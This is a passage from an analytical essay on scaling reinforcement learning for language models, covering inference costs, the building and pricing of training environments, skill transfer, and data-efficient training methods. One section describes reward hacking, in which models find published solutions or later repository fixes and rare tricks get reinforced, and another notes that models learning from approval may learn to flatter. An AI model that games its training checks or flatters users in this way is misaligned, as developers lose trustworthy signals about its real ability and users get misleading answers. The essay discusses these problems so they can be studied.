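That is also a reason to keep increasing RL spending after it matches pretraining spending. By his estimate, ten times more RL improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. Suppose a laboratory has spent $100 million each on pretraining and RL. The extra RL would cost $900 million once. Tripling the length of the model's answers would triple the cost of serving it. If serving would otherwise cost $450 million over the model's lifetime, the longer answers would also add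 $900 million. If serving would cost more than $450 million, RL is the cheaper way to get the improvement.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so serving costs well above $450 million are plausible for a popular model. Parity is therefore less of a turning point for the largest companies than Ord suggests. However, this comparison assumes that the extra RL doesn't also lengthen the model's answers, in which case the laboratory would pay for both the training and the longer answers.

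Epoch AI objects that the running cost doesn't stay high for long. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would be reversed in one and a half to two years.

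Developers contribute to this by training smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and writing software that produces each token with less computation. Cheaper chips also help. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, since very small models may never handle complicated tasks well. Models trained by imitation also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

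Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI later found an even faster fall in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, counting all the tokens it used. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The fall averaged 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a score and 32% two years later, which would be about 75-fold and 5-fold if each rate lasted a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they did not test this. If so, some of the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins, not lower running costs.

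These savings go to customers who still want last year's performance and will switch to whichever model is cheapest. Most customers don't buy AI that way. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the posted prices of models sold to software developers from January 2025 to July 2026. After adjusting for quality, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, far less than 13-fold. The data didn't establish any quality-adjusted decline in the price per completed task. Fortune (2026) reports that the price American businesses actually pay per token fell by a similar amount, 41%, between March and September 2026. But the share of their usage going to the most advanced models also fell, so part of the saving may come from buying weaker models.

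*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, shows both trends. The cost of reaching a given total score fell sharply, and models can now reliably answer nearly two-thirds of the questions for about a cent each. But correct answers to the same question have cost more since July 2026 than they did before 2026, because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell. A model can score about 88% for under $3 and about 95% for about $8, but the last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20.

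Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that models' time horizons doubled about every three months even under the strictest cost limit it tested. A time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks a model can complete about half the time. Redwood Research counted a success only when the model cost less than a set fraction of what a person would. The result suggests that longer reasoning is not the main source of recent progress, since limiting spending should otherwise have made models look much less impressive. Redwood Research cautions that at any given length, models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks, so the costs it observed may be too low for typical work.

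## Can enough training tasks be built, and do the skills carry over?

More RL compute is useful only if a laboratory has suitable tasks to train on. Pretraining could use text that people had already written, but developers have to build most RL tasks themselves. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, conclude that this work has become a key bottleneck. The more that skills learned in one environment carry over to others, the fewer tasks a laboratory needs and the less severe the bottleneck is.

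### From a bug fix to a training task

Coding tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk, because a huge number of programming problems already come with solutions. Kourabi and Patel describe the automated method behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, and expect that laboratories do something similar. The software starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. It keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem well enough, and that add or change tests. A language model reads each project's files and writes installation instructions. The software then runs the tests with and without the fix. At least one test must fail without the fix, every failing test must pass with it, and tests that passed before must still pass. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests.

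Developers can also have a language model plant bugs in working code and keep each bug that makes a test fail. This gives them many more tasks, though tasks built from real fixes probably better reflect the mistakes programmers make.

Office work rarely comes with tests. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, built by Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments. The shop has over 2,500 linked records, such as customers, orders and warranty rules, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Experts wrote the tasks and, in place of a test, gave each one a rubric of factual statements that a language model checks against the answer.

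In one task, the model must find all orders of a product in November, using a search tool that returns at most ten results. GPT-5.2 got ten orders, none from before 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A task can test for this mistake only if its designer has thought about how such work goes wrong, and that thinking is a large part of what laboratories pay for.

Some task builders start from recordings of real work. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts who invent tasks from scratch often produce contrived ones, whereas a screen recording shows what people actually do. With thousands of recordings of roughly the same job, a language model can draft most of the rubric, and a person then reviews it and decides how much each item counts. Meta has started recording its employees' screens, and in May 2026 it assigned about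 3,000 engineers to build tasks and environments full time. Company records are also sold for training agents. One seller, the Paris startup OOAK, says it has passed $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026).

### What a million tasks would cost

Suppliers often price the software and the tasks separately, since one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks:

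| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Especially complex software task | $20,000 (rare) | Barber and Denain |
| Decent coding task, July 2026 | over $5,000 | Kan and colleagues |

Exclusive use costs roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive use. The tasks can easily cost more than the copied website they run on. At $1,000 each, 300 tasks cost fifteen times as much as the website.

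Good tasks also get harder to write as models improve. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Mechanize, an environment company, pays software engineers over $400,000 a year and, according to Kan and colleagues, expects each to produce one good task a week. That comes to about $8,000 in pay per task.

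A leading laboratory could pay for a million training tasks. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes the laboratories' bet as training on millions of tasks in thousands of environments. A million tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion at the prices interviewees quoted, or $5 billion at $5,000 each. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026.

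Skilled labour may be harder to find than money. At one task per engineer per week, a million tasks would keep 20,000 engineers busy for a year. Mercor, which recruits experts to write tasks and grade answers, reported 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026, equal to about 4,800 full-time workers. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Laboratories also have to make sure contractors aren't just asking a language model to write the tasks.

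Suppliers' revenues suggest that demand is growing quickly, although most of the figures come from people with a stake in the trade. Mercor's chief executive claimed $3 billion in gross annualised revenue while announcing a funding round in November 2026, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports less promotional figures from a financial document obtained by The Information. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

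Sacra's *Surge AI* puts Surge's annualised revenue at $1.2 billion in 2024, but this is an outsider's estimate and mostly reflects data labelling. Kan and colleagues put the revenue of Surge, Mercor and Handshake at over $1 billion a year each. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the industry, and their article quotes an Anthropic researcher who is one author's roommate. Snorkel AI, which sells both datasets and environments, told Reuters that its annualised revenue had risen from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year (Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*).

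Nobody has published a total for environments alone. The closest thing to a measure of the shift comes from Scale AI, another supplier. It told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale's work may not be typical, because several laboratories mostly stopped using the company after Meta bought a large stake in it.

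### Verifiers that reward the wrong thing

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. A model training on a coding task might search for a published solution, or find the real fix in the later history of the repository. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to rule such tricks out. Reward hacking remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

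Larger runs make this harder because they give a model more chances to find a rare trick. Suppose a trick works in many of a developer's environments and the model tries it once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who watches 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A run of 5.3 million attempts, the size of R1-Zero's, would include it about 53 times. If the other attempts in the group fail, GRPO reinforces the trick strongly, as it does any rare success, and the trick becomes more common.

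The cost of checking tasks grows too. Two hours of expert review for each of a million tasks, at Mercor's average pay of just over $100 an hour, would cost at least $200 million. If a stronger model finds tricks that an earlier one missed, reviewers will have to repeat some of that work. Automation will help, and Snorkel already uses AI models for much of its quality control. Its chief executive told Reuters that he expects all useful data to need some human input for the foreseeable future, though he has a commercial interest in that view because Snorkel sells such input.

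Cheap tasks can cost more overall than expensive ones if more of them are unusable. Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all $200 tasks are unusable, but only a tenth of $2,000 tasks are. Each usable task then costs $5,200 at the lower price and about $4,900 at the higher one, including the money wasted on bad tasks. These figures leave out any harm done if a bad task teaches the model to cheat.

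### Practice that nobody can repeat

Patel argues that, besides having a reliable verifier, a training task has to be "grindable", by which he means that many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can copy a code repository a thousand times and have a thousand agents try to add the same feature. Checking whether an agent ordered the right item on Amazon is also easy, but Amazon will detect and block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Patel thinks this obstacle is an underrated reason why models learned to operate ordinary software more slowly than they learned to code, though he acknowledges other reasons, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

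Copies of websites solve the problem for shopping, but a court case can't be copied. It may take years, and nobody can rerun it with one argument changed to see whether that argument decided the outcome. Patel makes the same point about building a business, trading in the markets and winning an election.

Suppose one strategy wins 50% of the time and a better one wins 55%. A researcher would need about 1,600 attempts with each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is an ordinary amount of training for a coding task. A law firm would need more than 3,000 comparable cases, and the law and the judges would change before it had collected them.

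Scientific experiments fall somewhere in between. Kourabi and Patel write that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, while 64 attempts at a coding task cost very little. At $1,000 per experiment, 64 attempts at one biological task would cost $64,000. Periodic Labs, a company that trains models for materials research, plans to limit this cost by testing ideas in increasingly accurate simulators before running physical experiments.

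Defenders of RL scaling can reply that a lawyer doesn't learn only from verdicts. Finding precedents, spotting contradictions in testimony and drafting a contract are all repeatable, and a model that practises them should get better at the whole job. This seems right as far as it goes. What remains is judgement about a particular client, jury or market, and RL can teach that only if it carries over from other work or if someone can build a good enough simulation. (Learning from deployment would be another way, which the next section discusses.)

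### Models that build their own practice

Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can write accurate copies of common applications. He adds that rebuilding an application would also be a good training task for coding. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, whom Kan and colleagues quote, thinks existing algorithms could automate white-collar work if developers had enough of the right data, even if algorithmic progress stopped.

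Models can already write simple training environments in large numbers. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system, AWM, that generated more than 1,000. Each has a database behind it, so a verifier can check exactly what the model's actions changed. Training in these environments improved results on a standard test of tool use and on benchmarks unlike the training tasks. Another system, RLVE, uses 400 environments and makes each one harder when the model gets more than 90% of its tasks right, so the tasks don't become too easy to train on.

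The survey concludes that performance rises log-linearly with the number of environments, but that the gains "saturate quickly without diversity". *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) also suggests that variety matters. It compared an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with the same model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The model trained on synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests, which neither set had targeted, and solved more programming problems when allowed ten attempts.

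*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 automatically built environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. This comparison alone can't show that new environments had become redundant, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. If performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of environments, the first step should give about three times the gain of the second.

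Quality is still a problem. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that most people have a language model write a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. Better coding models should fix this, but they will have more trouble with environments whose rules nobody knows. A model can copy a messaging program because the program's behaviour is documented and easy to test. To simulate a jury, it would already have to know how juries react, which is what the training was meant to teach. If the simulation is wrong, the model being trained will learn arguments that persuade simulated jurors but may not persuade real ones.

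### Do the skills carry over?

If training in one environment made a model better everywhere, laboratories would need far fewer tasks, and it would matter less that some skills can't be trained directly. How well skills carry over depends on what differs between training and use.

Skills carry over to new facts with little trouble. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained small models to answer questions by searching invented worlds, where facts learned in pretraining could not help. The models did about as well in a newly generated world as in the training one, and only slightly worse in a world ten times larger, so they had learned to search and had not just memorised the answers.

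Skills also carry over well to harder tasks in the same environment. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters in five text-based environments. Training the larger model on only the easier half of the tasks in a simulated online shop raised its score on the harder half from 17% to 78%.

New environments are much more difficult. Xi and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five:

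| Training environment | Change there (points) | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Answering questions by searching | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Individual results varied widely. Training on search raised the shopping score from 29% to 47%, while training on the grid lowered it to 10%.

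If these spillovers added up, practice in a dozen other environments would help about as much as practice in the target environment itself. The total may be smaller, because similar environments teach overlapping skills, or larger, because variety could force the model to learn something general. The five-environment study is too small to show which is true. Xi and colleagues did find that the model could learn one environment after another while forgetting little, which helps a laboratory that keeps buying new ones.

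Mehta and colleagues report better transfer with a much larger model, the 357-billion-parameter GLM 4.6. They trained it on 1,000 tasks in the simulated parts shop, with 16 attempts at each. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also gained 7.4 points on an outside test of retail customer service, 6.8 on a test of long tasks across 32 applications, and 4.5 on a test of calling software functions. These outside gains were 40 to 65% as large as the gain in the shop, while the corresponding figure in Xi and colleagues' study was about 8%.

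Model size may explain part of the difference. The outside tests were also closer to the training, since they all involve calling software tools, and Surge had a commercial reason to highlight good results. The study attributes the transfer to realistic, varied tasks and expert rubrics, but it included no comparison with training in another environment, so it can't show that these features caused the transfer.

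An answer passes the test only if it satisfies every rubric item. One that satisfied nine of ten would fail, although it would earn a score of 0.9 during training. The low pass rates therefore don't show how much of each task the model got right. Full completion is usually the more relevant measure for an employer, because someone has to find and fix whatever the model missed.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers often confuse adding tasks with adding worlds that have different rules, and that the performance of today's agents often collapses when the rules change. Scale AI's head of product for RL environments told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". His company sells environments, so it benefits if customers believe they need more of them.

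How well skills transfer also depends on the base model. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues trained one of Google's Gemma models on the same mathematics problems as their Qwen model. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other worse. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a task mix that worked for its last model, or for a rival's, will transfer equally well in its next one.

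### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

A related debate is whether RL teaches a model anything new. In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models with the same models after RL. The trained models solved more problems when each model got only a few attempts per problem, but the base models solved more when given many attempts. Many people took this to mean that RL only made models better at finding answers they could already produce, and made them lose some others.

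This result is based on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt has a chance of $1-(1-p)^k$ of solving it within $k$ attempts. If a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%, the average score on a single attempt rises from about 10% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

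Cheng and colleagues summarise two replies. Liu and colleagues trained for much longer and reported that RL widened the range of problems a model could solve. Wen and colleagues showed that the comparison can change if the grader checks the reasoning as well as the final answer. Checking the reasoning is particularly important for the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time, so a high pass@1024 is weak evidence of reasoning.

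The October 2026 experiments suggest that each side was right about some tasks. RL usually lowered pass@1024 in mathematics but raised it on the BoxNet puzzle. Adding programming problems to the training set also changed whether RL raised or lowered the score on a programming-contest test.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at how the Qwen model solved 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model hadn't used on that question. On one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11. This doesn't prove that the strategy was new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of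 not appearing in 16 attempts.

If a base model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts and the trained model succeeds half the time, an employer has little reason to care whether the ability was already present. The distinction matters more to a laboratory deciding how many tasks to build. If RL mostly shifts a model towards strategies that work in practice, training on a narrow set of tasks can suppress strategies that other work requires, so the laboratory has to keep the mix broad. Where the base model has no workable strategy, the laboratory needs better pretraining, worked examples or easier tasks that lead up to the hard one.

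### A test made of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve all the games. When it launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software.

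That is a large gain for six months, and it counts against the view that scaled-up models can do only what they have practised. It is weaker evidence that RL on office tasks produces general learners, because outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI used in training. Small games are well suited to RL because they are easy to build, score and copy. Part of the result also comes from the software used to run the model. Astra scored 99.9% with different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

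The games also show the result of each move immediately and let the player try again. A model that learns quickly under those conditions might still struggle in a new business, where it could need a year to find out that its first decision was wrong.

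## Which data-efficient methods exist, and how much do they save?

Researchers have tried to get more out of each rollout, give the model more detailed feedback, let it learn from use after release, and get more out of limited pretraining text. They often report the saving as a multiple, such as "five times more data-efficient". *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains how to calculate one. The researcher picks a reference method, measures how its results improve with more data, and works out how much data it would need to match the new method. If the new method used one million examples and the reference would need five million, the multiple is five. A large multiple can therefore mean that the new method is good or that the reference was poor.

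### Getting more from each rollout

The simplest way to waste fewer rollouts is to choose tasks of the right difficulty. With 16 attempts per task, GRPO gets a usable signal from about 81% of tasks that the model solves 10% of the time, but from only about 15% of tasks it solves 1% of the time. The laboratory has to use some rollouts to measure each task's difficulty, and more to measure it again as the model improves. Microsoft AI's filter shows that choosing tasks this way is practical at large scale.

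A laboratory can also make several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, the rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model, so the software has to correct for the difference. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B with GRPO for five hours on each of five sets of science and tool-use questions. It averaged 63% with one update per batch and 70% with four. Olmo3-7B, another open model, gained less, averaging 61% with one update and 63% with four. Other settings may also have differed, so the extra updates may not explain the whole gain.

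PPO can distinguish good steps from bad ones within a rollout because its second model, the critic, predicts the final score at each token. If the critic raises its estimate of a coding attempt's chance of success from 40% to 70% when the model finds the bug, the steps that led there can receive a credit of 0.3, even if the model later spoils the fix. GRPO would penalise those steps along with everything else in the failed attempt. But the critic may be wrong, so developers mix its predictions with the actual result and choose how heavily to rely on it.

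*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. Only 96 of these runs trained language models, which had three or four billion parameters. The rest trained tiny networks to control a simulated pendulum or a running robot, tasks in which the researchers could measure the ideal update almost exactly.

They describe each method with two numbers. The first, $c$, measures how closely its average update points in the direction that would improve the score fastest, and is 1 for a perfect match. The second, $\nu$, measures how noisy the updates are. With $B$ rollouts per update, the match to expect is about

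$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Take invented values of $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$ with a critic, and $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$ for GRPO:

| Rollouts per update | With a critic | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

A larger batch averages out the noise but can't correct the critic's errors, so GRPO moves ahead at about 1,200 rollouts.

The language models followed a similar pattern. In one experiment, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on tasks by typing commands into a terminal. With 128 or 512 rollouts per update, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO. PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 rollouts, the methods tied, but GRPO used 18 to 29% less compute because it had no critic to train.

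Over 200 updates, the smaller PPO run used 25,600 rollouts against GRPO's 102,400, a fourfold saving. Wei and colleagues had already trained the critic on up to 16,000 other rollouts, and counting those could reduce the saving to 2.5-fold, unless the laboratory reuses the critic. The critic also saw the hidden tests that graded each task, and Wei and colleagues trained only once per setting.

This is good evidence that scale can make an efficient method unnecessary. Large laboratories can run large batches (Microsoft AI's had up to 12,000 rollouts), and at that size a critic may add little. But GRPO needed larger batches for longer tasks. On the pendulum, GRPO needed only 4 rollouts per update to beat a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic when the task took 5 actions, but it needed 65,536 when the task took 200. On the 200-action running task, versions of PPO that relied lightly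 on the critic still beat GRPO at 65,536 rollouts, the largest batch tested.

As tasks lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, a factor of 40, the noise in GRPO's updates grew 28-fold for the runner and 41-fold for the pendulum. If noise grows in proportion to length, a task ten times longer needs ten times as many rollouts per update, and each rollout is ten times longer, so each update takes a hundred times as many tokens. A laboratory that can train models on mathematics without a critic might still need one to train agents on work that lasts several days.

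### Feedback on every token

In on-policy distillation, a stronger model grades a weaker one's rollouts token by token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version in which the weaker model (the student) attempts a task and the stronger model (the teacher) calculates how likely it would have been to generate each token in the attempt. The token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If both gave the token 50%, the advantage is zero. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher only 5%, the advantage is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The extra compute is modest because the teacher only scores existing tokens, which is much faster than generating new ones.

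Alibaba's own test, cited by Thinking Machines Lab, compared on-policy distillation with RL. RL raised a Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. Thinking Machines Lab then used on-policy distillation to raise an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. It estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than training the model to imitate written solutions, but it extrapolated the number of solutions the model would have needed.

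None of these figures includes training the teacher. The teacher must first acquire its skill, often through RL, so the method is better at spreading an ability than at creating one. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that the method has still proved useful at the largest scale because RL in one subject tends to erode what the model learned in another. DeepSeek-V4's developers therefore used GRPO to train a separate specialist in each subject, then used the specialists to grade a single student. Nvidia did much the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten teachers.

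When no better teacher is available, a model can sometimes teach itself. Hübotter and colleagues propose self-distillation, which relies on a model's ability to spot a mistake after seeing the error message. Suppose the model writes a program and the verifier reports a division by zero on line 73. The software adds this message to the context and has the model recalculate the probability of every token in its original program. Tokens that led to the error should become less likely. The model is then trained to produce probabilities closer to the revised ones without seeing the message.

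Self-distillation uses extra compute only to reread the attempt. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% after self-distillation and 41.2% after GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts.

The coding result did not survive a stricter test. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out that the evaluation used the same problems as the training, with extra test cases. They trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table gives the change in score on the new problems after 200 steps, in points:

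| Model | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

For both Qwen models, GRPO overtook self-distillation even on the training problems after about 160 steps. Self-distillation had been ahead at 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended.

The science results are stronger, because Hübotter and colleagues tested them on separate questions. But the gains seem narrow. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry, its chemistry score rose from 41% to 78% with self-distillation and to 69% with GRPO. Its average score on biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points with self-distillation and rose by 1.6 with GRPO.

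*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) offers a likely reason. A model that has seen the answer tends to express little doubt, and training another copy to match it can suppress the "wait" and "perhaps" that come before a correction. Hübotter and colleagues counted answers up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's as an advantage, but on unfamiliar problems such short answers may be a sign of worse reasoning.

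Written feedback can also be used to let the model try again. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model receives a critique of its first attempt and writes a second. It is then trained to produce the better answer on the first try. This takes more compute than rereading because the model generates two attempts, but it could be worthwhile for long tasks, where a single score reveals little about what went wrong. Amazon's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* suggests written critiques for agents that operate websites, whose attempts can run to hundreds of steps.

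Cursor used a more limited form of self-distillation for Composer 2.5. Where the model had made a mistake, such as a bad tool call, Cursor inserted a short hint. It then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities it had given with the hint, and kept ordinary RL for the task as a whole. Adhinarta and colleagues tested self-distillation on its own, so their results don't rule out combining it with RL. Cursor's use of the combination in a commercial product shows that it can work at scale, but not how many rollouts it saves.

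GEPA revises prompts using written feedback, without changing the model's parameters. It runs the model on some tasks, and a language model reads the records, works out why attempts failed and rewrites the instructions. GEPA keeps the versions that do best on at least some tasks and repeats the process. One failure can produce a usable lesson, so GEPA may need far fewer rollouts than RL. It requires extra model calls, and usually a longer prompt in every later session. It also works only for lessons that someone can put into words, a limit that Patel and Zvi disagree about.

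### Learning from use

To learn from deployment, a developer would have to collect sessions, identify what went well or badly in each, update the parameters, and check that nothing else had got worse before releasing the new version. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that the most valuable data comes from deployment, because only real use shows what organisations want and which mistakes a model makes in their work.

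GRPO isn't suited to continual learning, because it needs several attempts at the same task to compare each one with the group's average. PPO can learn from a single attempt, because it uses a critic's prediction in place of that average. Self-distillation can learn from a single correction. PPO and self-distillation may therefore matter more for continual learning than their savings in ordinary training suggest.

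Hübotter and colleagues demonstrated a limited form of learning during use. They used self-distillation to update a model's parameters while it worked on a single very hard programming problem, using the error messages from its failed attempts. GRPO would have learned nothing before the first success. On problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, self-distillation found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. However, the model could retry without limit, and a verifier confirmed the answer.

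In most real work, the reward is much less clear than it is for Cursor Tab, where a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion at once. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up, and a model that learns from approval may learn to flatter. Most work is also slower to judge and harder to repeat. Dwarkesh Patel notes that learning in a changing world, with no chance to start over, is a known open problem in RL.

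Privacy is also an obstacle. A session may contain a company's plans or a patient's records, and a model trained on it could repeat them to another customer. The developer could instead train a separate LoRA add-on for each company, but, as with notes, what the model learned from one company would not help the others.

Researchers have made more progress on forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents and found that this made the model worse at following instructions. It then used the earlier version as a teacher for on-policy distillation. According to Hugging Face, this restored the lost behaviour while keeping the new knowledge. GLM-5's developers did the same with a much larger model, using earlier versions to recover skills that later stages of RL had damaged.

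This could be an important part of continual learning, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved. The new facts came from documents that Thinking Machines Lab had already collected, so the model didn't have to discover them while working. The developer also needs to know which old skills to protect. Adhinarta and colleagues cite research by Wang and colleagues in which self-distillation generalised poorly during continual learning.

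### More compute for the same text

Pretraining has a different shortage, a lack of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. The paper asks how to train the best model on a fixed amount of text with no limit on compute.

They used 200 million tokens, about as many words as a person hears and reads by adulthood. Repeating the text or enlarging the model soon stopped helping, because the model began to memorise. They therefore increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models (an ensemble) on the same text, each with a different random start and text order, and averaged their predictions. This helps because each model learns somewhat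 different patterns.

A single model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay did as well as the standard method would with 2.1 times as much text, and an ensemble of five did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much. The headline figure of 5.17 times is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size.

The method uses some 11,000 times as much compute as a common rule would suggest for the same text. The rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which for 200 million tokens means a model with 10 million parameters and a single pass through the text. The method instead trains five models, each 140 times larger, for about 16 passes. With the same compute and unlimited text, a laboratory following the rule could train a model about 100 times larger than the 10-million-parameter one on about 100 times more text, so the method makes sense only when no more text of the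 right kind is available. The result can take less compute to run, though. Kim and colleagues trained one small model on text written by an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the improvement.

They also report a 17.5-fold data saving in mathematics. They trained Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight of the resulting models averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens with previously published settings. But those settings were a weak baseline, since a model trained with them on the 4 billion tokens scored only 30.6%. Smaller batches and repeated text raised this to 35.8% without an ensemble, and the 73-billion-token run used neither.

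Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, found a cheaper way to build an ensemble. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate within one long run. Each rise pushes the model away from its current solution, and each fall lets it settle into another, which they save. They train each new copy partly to match the predictions of the last, and then use a small set of unused text to decide how much weight each copy should get. Their model had 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of text:

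| Method | Passes through the text, all models together | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained models | 256 | about 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | about 12 times |
| q0, scaled up | 960 | about 12.9 times |

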